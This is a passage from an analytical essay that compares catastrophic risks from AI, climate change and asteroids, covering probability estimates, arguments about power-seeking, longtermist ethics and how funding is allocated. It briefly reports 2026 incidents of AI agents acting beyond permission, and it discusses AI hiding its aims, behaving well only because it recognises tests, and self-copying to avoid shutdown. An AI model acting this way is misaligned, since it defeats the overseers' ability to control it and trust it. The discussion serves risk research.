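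Seth Baum replied in a 2020 paper, summarised by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that the best-performing methods in the review were also the hardest to use, and that an estimate means little without a stated level of severity. He also questioned how often anyone needs a number, because an action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but argued that researchers could easily improve both.

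Baum's test helps identify when the weakness of the AI figures matters. Requiring developers to report dangerous failures costs little, so a government can justify it at almost any plausible probability. Stopping AI development would cost a great deal, and unreliable figures are a bigger problem for that decision because it depends heavily on whether the risk is 0.01 or 10 per cent.

### The argument from power-seeking

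No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so estimates of its likelihood depend heavily on the argument for expecting one. Joe Carlsmith set out the leading version in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He broke the argument into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that act on their own plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
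| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses control, and this is an existential catastrophe | about 37% |

The first four multiply to about 14 per cent. Carlsmith's final estimate was 5 per cent, which implies the last figure.

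Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the third and fourth steps. Both depend on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad replies that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by every available means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if a wide range of AI systems would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control, a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

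Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. One system, rewarded when it could see few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys but ignored the chests they opened. But these systems were very simple, and he argues that a slightly wrong goal is not enough to cause a catastrophe. The system would have to give human control far too little weight, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, a well-known example of a goal gone wrong. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

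This is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. A model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently while working on a task. Thorstad himself notes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have a reason to hide that aim.

His criticism of the mathematical version is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. If the rewards are shuffled at random among the states, being switched off has the highest reward only one time in five, so the agent would usually do better by avoiding it.

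Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large region of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states in which the agent counts sheep, and there are four states outside it, the same shuffling of goals makes Dreamland the best choice 100 times out of 104. Either developers could make most agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent wants. Thorstad favours the second conclusion. Developers do not pick goals by shuffling them, and a person brought up to help others does not avoid crime just by luck, even though many crimes are possible.

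If his objections succeed, they remove a leading reason to expect a catastrophe, but they do not prove that one is unlikely. They also do not address misuse or a gradual loss of control. Cutting the third step in Carlsmith's table from 40 to 10 per cent and the fourth from 65 to 20 per cent would lower the total to about 0.4 per cent, close to the superforecasters' median. AI would still rank far above asteroids, but its lead over climate change would be small enough to depend on the climate estimate used. Thorstad similarly concludes that doubts about AI risk make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

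### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted beyond what people had permitted. These incidents support one part of the argument, that a capable system may pursue a task by means its developers have ruled out. They also make a model's good answers about morality less reassuring. But breaking a rule to complete a task does not show that an agent wants lasting power over humanity or could get it. In Thorstad's terms, the incidents support a weak form of goal pursuit and leave the catastrophic form unresolved.

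No one can convert counts of AI incidents into a probability of extinction. Beard and colleagues discuss using near misses to estimate how likely rare disasters are, which works well for asteroids because the geometry is known. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if we ignore gravity, roughly 60², or 3,600, asteroids pass within the Moon's distance for each one that hits Earth. Nobody knows how many AI incidents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether that ratio is finite.

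The incidents could still change minds. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study were not persuaded by theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown. In FRI's illustration of a good warning sign, a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent and gives the sign a 20 per cent chance of appearing would rise to about 3.4 per cent if it appeared and fall to 0.4 per cent if it did not. The higher figure is still far below the worried group's 20 per cent, but slightly above the AI experts' median in the tournament.

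## Does extinction count for more than other disasters?

Most of the best-known estimates of AI risk are for human extinction, while most of the harm scientists expect from warming would leave billions of people alive. Comparing the two risks requires deciding how much worse human extinction would be than the deaths of a very large number of people.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In 1984 Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he saw a much greater difference between the two wars. With today's population of 8.2 billion, the 99 per cent war would kill 8.1 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill only 82 million more. But those 82 million people could otherwise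 have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which Parfit put at a billion years or more, and their deaths would prevent all of those lives.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates the number of future lives at stake. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The rule covers only what people do for the good of humanity as a whole, and he accepts that there are other moral aims.

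Some people who care just as much about the distant future reject maxipok. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable through permanent authoritarian rule. Someone following maxipok would choose the world government, even though the expected value of the future would be 95 per cent of its maximum with that government and 99 per cent without it.

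### Two examples from Greaves and MacAskill

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They compare work on asteroids and AI with distributing malaria bednets, one of the best ways to help people now. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

For asteroids, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts from a 1 in 150 million chance that an undiscovered object more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next century. It assumes that the impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. Finding all such objects would therefore lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion. For AI, the paper assumes that there is a 0.1 per cent chance of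 a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of those catastrophes, which would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000.

The number of lives saved depends on how many people the future would otherwise contain.

| Expected number of future lives | Saved per $100 on asteroid detection | Saved per $100 on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main estimate) | 300,000 | 1 trillion |
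| 10^18 (low estimate) | 0.3 | 1 million |
| 10^14 (restricted estimate) | 0.00003 | 100 |

The restricted estimate assumes that 10 billion people live in each century for a million years and never leave the Earth. On this estimate, AI safety still saves far more lives per dollar than bednets, but further asteroid detection saves far fewer. The first big asteroid survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, saved an estimated 0.05 lives per $100 under the same assumptions, which is still more than bednets save.

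AI safety beats asteroid detection by a factor of more than three million in every row, because both depend on the size of the future in the same way. The lead comes entirely from the assumed probabilities, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard evidence for the effect of AI spending. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, fewer than the same money spent on bednets. They consider that combination of figures unreasonable but concede that this is contentious.

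### Counting only people alive now

Parfit's argument makes no difference to someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today. For a population of 8.2 billion, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000,000 risk from asteroids and comets gives 8,200 expected deaths. For extinction from AI, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent gives 31 million, and the AI experts' estimate of 3 per cent gives 246 million.

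For warming, we need a projected death toll instead. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) added temperature-related deaths to Nordhaus's DICE model. According to Health Policy Watch's *Climate Change Could Become Leading Global Risk Factor for Health*, Bressler projects 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and 9 million at 2.4°C. A straight line between the two totals gives about 26 million deaths at 2.8°C, UNEP's latest projection under current policies. His model would probably give a lower figure, because its death totals rise more steeply as warming increases.

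At the 529,000 deaths a year that the RAND study cites, about 40 million people would die in 75 years.

| Climate deaths to 2100 | Against AI at 0.38% (31 million) | Against AI at 3% (246 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million (2.4°C) | AI first | AI first |
| 26 million (2.8°C) | AI first, narrowly | AI first |
| 40 million (RAND's source) | Climate first | AI first |
| 83 million (4.1°C) | Climate first | AI first |

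Asteroids rank last in every case. AI ranks first on the experts' estimate, but on the superforecasters' estimate AI and climate change are too close to rank.

Some estimates of climate deaths are higher. Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* projects 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 if emissions stay high. In a population of 10 billion, that would be 7.3 million deaths that year. If the yearly toll rose steadily from zero in 2020, the total by 2100 would be about 290 million, more than the experts' figure for AI. But few researchers now expect emissions that high.

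The comparison also mixes two kinds of measure. The AI and asteroid figures are a small probability multiplied by the number of people alive, while the climate figure is a forecast of deaths in one fairly likely future. Bressler leaves out infectious disease and war, and SciTechDaily quotes him as saying his estimate could be "a vast underestimate".

Deaths are a poor measure of some harms. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, points out that US death rates fell for almost every age group between 1930 and 1933, the worst years of the Great Depression. A hotter world could be much more miserable without many more deaths.

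The AI figures are also incomplete, because they leave out disasters with survivors. Superforecasters put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13 per cent. Subtracting their 0.38 per cent for extinction leaves 1.75 per cent for disasters with survivors. A tenth of humanity is 820 million people, so these disasters add at least 14 million expected deaths. This estimate is rough, because the difference between two medians isn't always the median difference. It raises the superforecasters' total for AI to 45 million, more than all but the highest climate toll in the table.

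The sum also doesn't strictly count people alive now. The superforecasters place most of the extinction risk from AI after 2050, and an extinction in 2090 would kill mostly people who are not yet born. Heat kills mainly the old, so many of the people it kills in 2090 are alive today. Counting only people alive now would therefore give climate change more weight relative to AI. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would give AI more weight, because extinction would also kill the young.

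### Adding future generations

The restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives is about 12,000 times the present population. Multiplying it by Ord's asteroid risk gives an expected loss of 100 million lives, more than Bressler's climate toll at any temperature. This moves asteroids from a distant last place to second, assuming that warming has no chance of causing extinction and kills nobody after 2100.

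Neither condition is realistic. If warming killed 500,000 people a year for a thousand years, it would kill 500 million, enough to put climate change back in second place. Climate change would also rank second if its chance of causing extinction were above one in a million. If Ord's entire 1 in 1,000 risk for climate change were a risk of extinction, we would lose 100 billion lives to warming on average, a thousand times as many as to asteroids. The superforecasters' figure for AI would still be almost four times as high, at 380 billion.

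Permanent damage can matter as much as extinction. Parfit's comparison assumes that the 1 per cent who survive rebuild, as Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* makes explicit. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, accept Parfit's ethics but dispute the assumption that population returns to its old level after any disaster short of extinction. If the population never fully recovered, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would also prevent a great many future lives. Similarly, if warming left the Earth able to support 0.1 per cent fewer people for the next million years, it would prevent 100 billion lives, the same expected loss as a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. This is one of the better longtermist arguments for climate policy, because it is easier to imagine how warming could shrink the supply of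 good farmland than how it could kill everyone.

### A discount rate of 3 per cent

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a death a century from now counts for a nineteenth as much as a death today. About 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now count for as much as one today.

The restricted estimate implies 100 million births a year. At 3 per cent, the value of all those births, for as long as humanity lasts, is

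100 million ÷ 0.03 = 3.3 billion lives

which is less than half the number of people already alive. Future generations then add about 40 per cent to the loss from extinction, instead of multiplying it by 12,000. The last column of the table below assumes that all the losses occur 50 years from now, which divides each of them by a further 4.4 and leaves the order unchanged.

| Lives lost on average | Only people alive now | With future generations | With future generations, at 3% |
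|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts (3%) | 246 million | 3 trillion | 79 million |
| AI, superforecasters (0.38%) | 31 million | 380 billion | 10 million |
| Climate, deaths to 2100 at 2.8°C | 26 million | 26 million | 6 million |
| Climate, the same deaths plus a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction | 35 million | 100 billion | 9 million |
| Asteroids and comets | 8,200 | 100 million | 2,600 |

With discounting, asteroids rank last again, and climate change and the superforecasters' figure for AI are again close together. AI ranks first in every column when the experts' estimate is used.

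Economists who use a rate of 3 per cent usually apply it to money. A standard formula for that rate is

discount rate = δ + η × *g*

where *g* is the growth of consumption per person and η is the aversion to risk that also appears in Weitzman's theorem. The remaining term, δ (delta), is pure time preference, which gives people's welfare less weight only because it comes later. With growth of 2 per cent and η at 1.5, the rate is 3 per cent even if δ is zero. An extra dollar will matter less to richer descendants, which is a good reason to discount dollars. But being rich does not make death any less bad, so discounting lives at 3 per cent requires a δ of 3 per cent.

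Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument fails if δ, the rate of pure time preference, is even modestly above zero. They defend a rate of zero on the grounds that nearly all moral philosophers accept it. Economists are more divided. In a survey of discounting specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

### What if the danger never passes?

A future full of other dangers is also worth less, even with no discounting. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, supposes that every century has the same value *v* and the same probability *r* of ending in extinction. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

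*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* ÷ *r*

If the risk of extinction per century, *r*, stays at 20 per cent, the expected value of the future after this century is only five centuries' worth. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the chance of reaching that future by 20 percentage points, for an average gain of one century's worth. People who think the risk is very high therefore have the least to gain from reducing it now, unless they also expect it to fall later.

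With 10 billion people per century, five centuries hold 50 billion lives, far fewer than 10^14. Ord's estimate of asteroid risk then implies 50,000 lives lost on average, well below Bressler's 26 million for warming. The superforecasters' estimate for AI implies 190 million, so AI still ranks first. Someone who shares the superforecasters' low estimate of 1 per cent for extinction from all causes, and treats it as a rate per century, can expect 100 centuries instead of five, so the argument is much weaker for them.

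Bostrom gives reasons to expect the danger to pass once humanity has developed nearly all the technology it can. Colonies in space would survive a disaster on one planet, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, and 1 in 10,000 per century after that. The future after this century is then worth about 8,000 centuries. Even someone who gives this scenario only a 1 in 20 chance should expect about 400 centuries.

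This reply relies on a forecast that nobody can test yet. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier post about the argument, notes that a well-known model of falling risk assumes safety research lowers the danger exponentially, and fast enough. That assumption could fail if new technologies keep bringing new dangers.

### People who will never exist

Many people doubt that preventing someone's existence harms anyone. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person. Extinction is then terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss. For people who hold this view, the relevant figures are in the first column of the table, where the order of AI and climate change depends on whose estimate they accept. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* suggests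 that strongly prioritizing AI safety probably requires some concern for future people.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI differs from asteroids because there could still be an enormous future population after an AI system, or a dictator using one, took permanent control. How well those lives went would depend on what people do now, and improving them is valuable on most views, whether or not it is good to create more people. However, the reply covers only some AI catastrophes, and the future population might consist largely of AI systems, whose moral status is uncertain.

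A strict person-affecting view also weakens the case for climate policy. A large change in energy or transport alters who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people are born. People born after high emissions cannot complain that the emissions made them worse off, because they would never have existed otherwise. Greaves and MacAskill consider it obvious that governments should still limit warming for the sake of future people, so they count this implication against the view.

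Other reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on adding up future lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Extinction would end that project, while a disaster with survivors might only interrupt it. This view supports giving extinction extra weight, but it does not establish how many present deaths would be as bad as extinction.

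### Duties to people harmed now

Adding up lives ignores who caused the harm. NDTV's *Climate Change Must Be Declared A 'Global Health Emergency'* reports the Lancet's 2026 estimate that heat killed 710,000 people in 2023, and that climate change was responsible for more than 70 per cent of those deaths. That figure doesn't subtract deaths that milder winters prevent. SciTechDaily reports Bressler's estimate that every 4,434 tonnes of extra carbon dioxide causes one death by 2100. That is the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans or 146 average Nigerians.

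Poor countries also have less protection from the heat. Climate Impact Lab (2026) expects warming to cause 55 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people in Djibouti by 2050 and 25 in Kuwait, although the two countries have similar climates.

Many people believe that the duty to stop harming others is stronger than the duty to help them. If so, rich countries have a reason to cut emissions that they don't have for preventing asteroid impacts, which are nobody's fault. AI companies may have a similar duty, since they expose people to danger without their consent.

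Greaves and MacAskill answer objections of this kind with an argument about stakes. They think that when a choice matters enormously, breaks no serious moral rule and requires fairly little sacrifice, one ought to choose something close to the best option. This argument applies to a donor deciding between AI safety and bednets. It applies less clearly to a government if its country's emissions are killing people abroad, because the rule against harming others may be one of those serious moral rules.

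### Tiny probabilities

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but a donor who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their own argument might fail.

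Any rule that avoids gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous prize has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show with a long series of bets. Each bet has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a far larger prize. Someone who always moves to the next bet ends up with the kind of gamble the rule is meant to avoid, so following the rule means stopping at some point and turning down a far larger prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower.

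The other reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny for a whole society. People wear helmets to guard against the roughly 1 in 1 million risk of dying on a 35-mile bike ride. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, if their assumptions are right. They are less sure that this reply works for individuals, because a $10,000 gift might have only a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting one.

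This reply does not help their asteroid example. Spending $1.2 billion to find the last 10-kilometre asteroids has a 1 in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction, so even a government that paid the full amount would have a far smaller chance of success than the individual donor to AI safety. Searching for smaller asteroids is easier to defend, because a warning about one could save a city of people alive today.

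## What would more money achieve?

The world spends hundreds or thousands of times as much on climate change as on either of the other two risks. If money does the most good where little has been spent, the next dollar should go to AI safety or asteroid defence. But a budget can also be small because nobody knows what to buy, or because people have already bought most of what is available.

### Current spending

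The White House requested $304.2 million for planetary defence in the 2026 fiscal year, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). This included $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding asteroids, and about $38 million for everything else. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). If the rest of the programme received what the White House requested, the total was about $338 million.

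The White House wants to cut NASA's science spending by 46 per cent in the 2027 budget, though *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) notes that NEO Surveyor would keep its funding. A House committee would give the mission at least $283.7 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. By November 2026 Congress had not passed a full-year budget, and a stopgap law was keeping NASA's funding flat until 11 December, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*.

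| Work | Yearly amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| NASA planetary defence | $304 million (requested, 2026) | All NASA work on hazardous asteroids and comets |
| NEO Surveyor alone | $300 million (enacted, 2026) | One telescope |
| ESA's Hera mission | about €50 million | Its €360 million cost, spread over 2019–2026 |
| Climate finance | about $1.9 trillion (2023) | Public and private investment in cutting emissions and adapting to warming |
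| Climate mitigation alone | about $1.7 trillion | Nine tenths of the line above |
| AI, catastrophic risk only | $50 million (2020) | Work aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe |
| AI, alignment and control | about $300 million | 1,000 people at an assumed $300,000 each |
| AI, all risk reduction | up to $3 billion | 10,000 people at the same cost |

Hera is only part of what ESA spends on planetary defence, so the European figure is a minimum. Spending on Hera and NASA's planetary defence work comes to about $400 million a year.

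The climate total of $1.9 trillion comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group that tracks climate investment and usually finds that about nine tenths of it goes to mitigation. Much of this money earns a return. For example, a company that builds a wind farm expects to sell the electricity. The total is therefore far more than people have given up for the sake of the climate.

The AI total depends most on what one counts. The highest figure in the table is 60 times the lowest, and the two larger figures are rough conversions of staff numbers from 80,000 Hours. AI companies rarely publish separate safety budgets, and such a budget would be hard to define because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Government money is hard to classify too. Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants, reports that Congress directed $55 million of the US standards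 agency's 2026 budget to "AI standards and safety research", which could cover anything from tests for dangerous abilities to rules for documenting software. All these sums are small compared with spending on making AI more capable, which was already billions of dollars in 2020, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*.

### Why neglect matters

People who work on a problem usually start with the measures that achieve most for the money, so later money achieves less. A common way to model this is to assume that each doubling of spending removes the same share of the problem. On that assumption, doubling AI safety spending from $300 million to $600 million would reduce AI risk by the same proportion as doubling climate mitigation spending from $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion would reduce climate risk. The increase in AI safety spending would cost less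 than a five-thousandth as much.

Suppose that a doubling removes a share *k* of the expected deaths, that a risk causes *L* expected deaths a year, and that yearly spending is *S*. The cost of preventing one more death is then

0.69 × *S* ÷ (*k* × *L*)

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. It accounts for the next death being cheaper to prevent than the average death over the doubling, because the first dollars do more good than the last.

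The table below uses the same invented value of *k*, 10 per cent, for all three risks. For asteroids, *L* is the 2010 estimate of 91 deaths a year. For climate change, it is 26 million deaths by 2100, spread over 75 years. For AI, it is the chance of extinction by 2100 multiplied by today's population and spread over the same period. The low AI probability is 0.01 per cent, and the high one is 3 per cent, the median forecast of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

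| | Expected deaths a year | Yearly spending | Cost of preventing one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 91 | $400 million | $30 million |
| Climate change | 350,000 | $1.7 trillion | $34 million |
| AI, low probability, broad count of spending | 11,000 | $3 billion | $1.9 million |
| AI, low probability, narrow count | 11,000 | $300 million | $190,000 |
| AI, high probability, broad count | 3.3 million | $3 billion | $6,300 |
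| AI, high probability, narrow count | 3.3 million | $300 million | $630 |

Reducing AI risk is the best use of money in every case, even if the chance of extinction is only 1 in 10,000. In the last row, it saves a life for less than a sixth of what it costs to save one with malaria bednets. That result is a reason to doubt the assumption that a doubling works equally well for all three risks.

The assumption is not needed for climate change and asteroids. At Bressler's rate of one death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a project that cuts emissions at $100 a tonne prevents a death for about $440,000, roughly a seventy-fifth of the cost in the table. This is partly because another $1.7 trillion a year, spent at $100 a tonne, would prevent 17 billion tonnes of emissions, which is more than two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide emissions rather than a tenth. Harm also rises steeply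 with temperature, so preventing the last few tenths of a degree of warming saves more lives per degree than the average. The true cost is probably higher than $440,000, because Bressler's figure assumes high emissions and each tonne does less damage in a cooler world. But it would have to be 12 times higher to reach the $5.5 million per life that the 2010 figures imply for a programme that halved the asteroid risk, whereas the two costs are almost equal in the table.

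No direct estimate of this kind exists for AI, because nobody has measured how much risk a given safety project removes. But we can calculate what share of the risk a doubling of AI safety spending would have to remove to match climate mitigation, at $440,000 per death prevented.

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | If current spending is $300 million | If current spending is $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
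| 0.01% | 4.3% | 43% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 0.014% | 0.14% |

If doubling AI safety spending would remove 1 per cent of the risk, it is a much better use of money than spending on climate change at the experts' probability, but a worse one at the lowest probability. At the superforecasters' probability, the answer depends on which spending total is right. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept a much smaller reduction in risk. The ranking of AI and climate change therefore depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe and on how much safety spending would reduce it, and the evidence on the second is weaker.

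### What success would look like

Planetary defence has an end point, which is a nearly complete catalogue of dangerous asteroids and a tested way to deflect one. Astronomers can estimate how complete the catalogue is, and they measured, to within a minute, how much the DART spacecraft's crash changed an asteroid's orbital period. NASA assumes in its plans that the largest expense will soon be over. It projected $346.3 million for planetary defence in 2027, the year of NEO Surveyor's launch, and $81.0 million in 2028.

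Climate policy has a target and a good measure of progress, since UNEP compares emissions with the agreed temperature limits every year. But thousands of governments and companies, and billions of households, have to act before emissions change. Emissions were almost the same in 2025 as in 2024, despite record investment. Some of that investment only meets growing demand for energy, and some would have happened without any concern for the climate. A funder can still judge whether a particular project worked by how many tonnes of emissions it prevented and at what cost.

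AI safety has no agreed measure of success, and researchers who disagree about the risk have not settled on any result that would convince all of them that a system is safe. Developers can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request or breaks a rule during a test. Bad results are useful evidence, but good results are harder to interpret. A capable system might behave well because it recognises the test, and a method that controls this year's systems might fail on next year's.

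Some work on AI risk has clear goals. A company can protect a trained model's files from theft, and a government can require outside testing before release. Each could check whether it had done so, but not how much the chance of a catastrophe had fallen as a result.

A problem can be easy to measure but hard to solve, as emissions show. AI safety research may be working even though there is no measure of its progress, but a funder can spend money on useless work for years without finding out. This is a reason to support several different approaches and to pay for better measures.

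### Where research attention has gone

Research papers also indicate which risks people neglect. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437, grouped them by the number of references they shared, and discarded groups on unrelated subjects, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient.

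The field grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Usually about a quarter of each year's documents are about AI, and in the preprint of their study, Jehn and colleagues describe climate change as a close second. They call research on asteroids and comets "clearly missing". They suggest this is partly because a large impact is unlikely soon, and partly because its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter, which other researchers already study.

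Most of the change in research on catastrophic risks has been growth in the field as a whole, rather than a shift of attention from one of the three risks to the next. Jehn and colleagues found that general philosophical and governance questions dominated until about 2010, and that the shares of the different topics have stayed fairly similar since then, though they think the field's early interest in AI has intensified. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* claims instead that the field began with natural risks, turned to climate change around 2010 and turned to AI in the last decade.

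The study is good evidence of what one small research community writes about, but its search terms prevent it from measuring how much attention each risk gets worldwide. Astronomers were studying impacts long before anyone used the phrase "global catastrophic risk", and most climate scientists don't use it. Technical work on AI safety often appears on online forums, which the catalogue does not cover. A quarter of 150 is fewer than 40 documents a year, a small output for a subject with around 1,000 people working on alignment and control alone.

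In 2020 the number of documents on catastrophic risk fell, although science as a whole published no less than usual. Papers on pandemics increased, while every other topic shrank or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had left other risks to work on Covid-19. If so, the field was limited in the short run by a roughly fixed number of researchers, and extra work on one risk meant less on the others.

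### When a small budget misleads

NASA's projected cut for 2028 shows a weakness in the doubling rule. When the planetary defence budget falls to about a quarter of its former size, the rule makes the next dollar four times as valuable. But the telescope that most of the earlier money was spent on will be in orbit finding asteroids, which leaves fewer to find with further spending. The rule should use everything achieved so far, because one year's budget is a poor guide to that when the money buys equipment that lasts.

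More money for the telescope would probably do little now. Congress's $300 million for 2026 and the House committee's figure for 2027 add up to $583.7 million, slightly more than the $571.8 million the White House planned for the two years. The American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026) says the 2027 money is enough to keep the launch on schedule. Once the catalogue is 90 per cent complete, further searching can find only the last tenth of the objects. Extra money would probably do the most good in the gaps, such as comets, large asteroids and short warning times, or in small projects at risk of losing their funding. One such project is OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to study the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to the Earth in 2029. The White House wanted to cancel it in 2026, but Congress kept it going for $20 million.

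The opposite mistake is possible with climate change, where some work is neglected despite huge total spending. The world invests $1.9 trillion a year in climate finance, yet in 2026 the White House proposed cancelling Terra, Aqua and Aura, three satellites that observe the Earth's surface and atmosphere. Kiraly lists their combined funding that year as $30.7 million, about a sixty-thousandth of climate finance. Dreier reports that the 2027 request would also end two missions that measure carbon dioxide from orbit. Such measurements could show early on if forests or thawing ground began to release more carbon.

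Research on the worst outcomes may be a similar case, as Kemp and colleagues argued in "Climate Endgame". The bibliometric study by Jehn and colleagues gives this some support. Among the papers it found on climate change as a global catastrophic risk, only two explored what an existential risk from climate change would be. Kemp is a co-author of both works, so this is not an independent check, and the search would miss climate scientists who study collapse in other terms. Still, a few million dollars would pay for a large increase in this research, which a donor who rules out climate change as a cause because of its total budget would never consider.

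AI safety may lack people and ideas more than money. If funders double their spending but the number of capable researchers rises by only 10 per cent, much of the money will go into higher salaries or weaker projects. Under the doubling rule, a 10 per cent increase in researchers achieves about a seventh as much as a doubling would. The sudden shift to pandemic research in 2020 suggests that such limits exist. They matter less over ten years than over one, because money can pay for training, and good salaries can attract people from other parts of computer science.

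A shortage of ideas is harder to fix with money. If nobody knows how to make a highly capable system safe, the hundredth team to try the same approach may add nothing. But when few people work in a field, they have tried few approaches, so neglect may have caused the shortage.

Some safety research could increase the danger by speeding up AI development. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies then used it to turn language models into chatbots that attracted hundreds of millions of users, which brought more money and competition into the industry. The method also made models better at following instructions, so its overall effect on the risk is unclear.

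A small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit. If doubling spending removes 1 per cent of a 3 per cent risk, the risk falls by 0.03 percentage points. If the research also helped companies build dangerous systems before anyone could control them, and this raised the risk by 0.03 points, there would be no net reduction in risk. Funders can reduce this problem by choosing work that adds little to what AI systems can do, such as tests for deception or better protection against theft.

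## Timing, and how the three risks affect one another

A donor who knew what each dollar would achieve would still have to decide when to spend it. People can start late on some dangers and catch up, but not on others. The three risks also affect how large the others are, so work on one may also help with another.

### State risks and transition risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted existential risks by how they depend on time. A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts, so the total risk grows each year. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, arises once, while people pass through a change. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. This is a reason to reduce any state risk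 early. With a step risk, whether it is better to hurry or wait depends on what people would do with the extra time.

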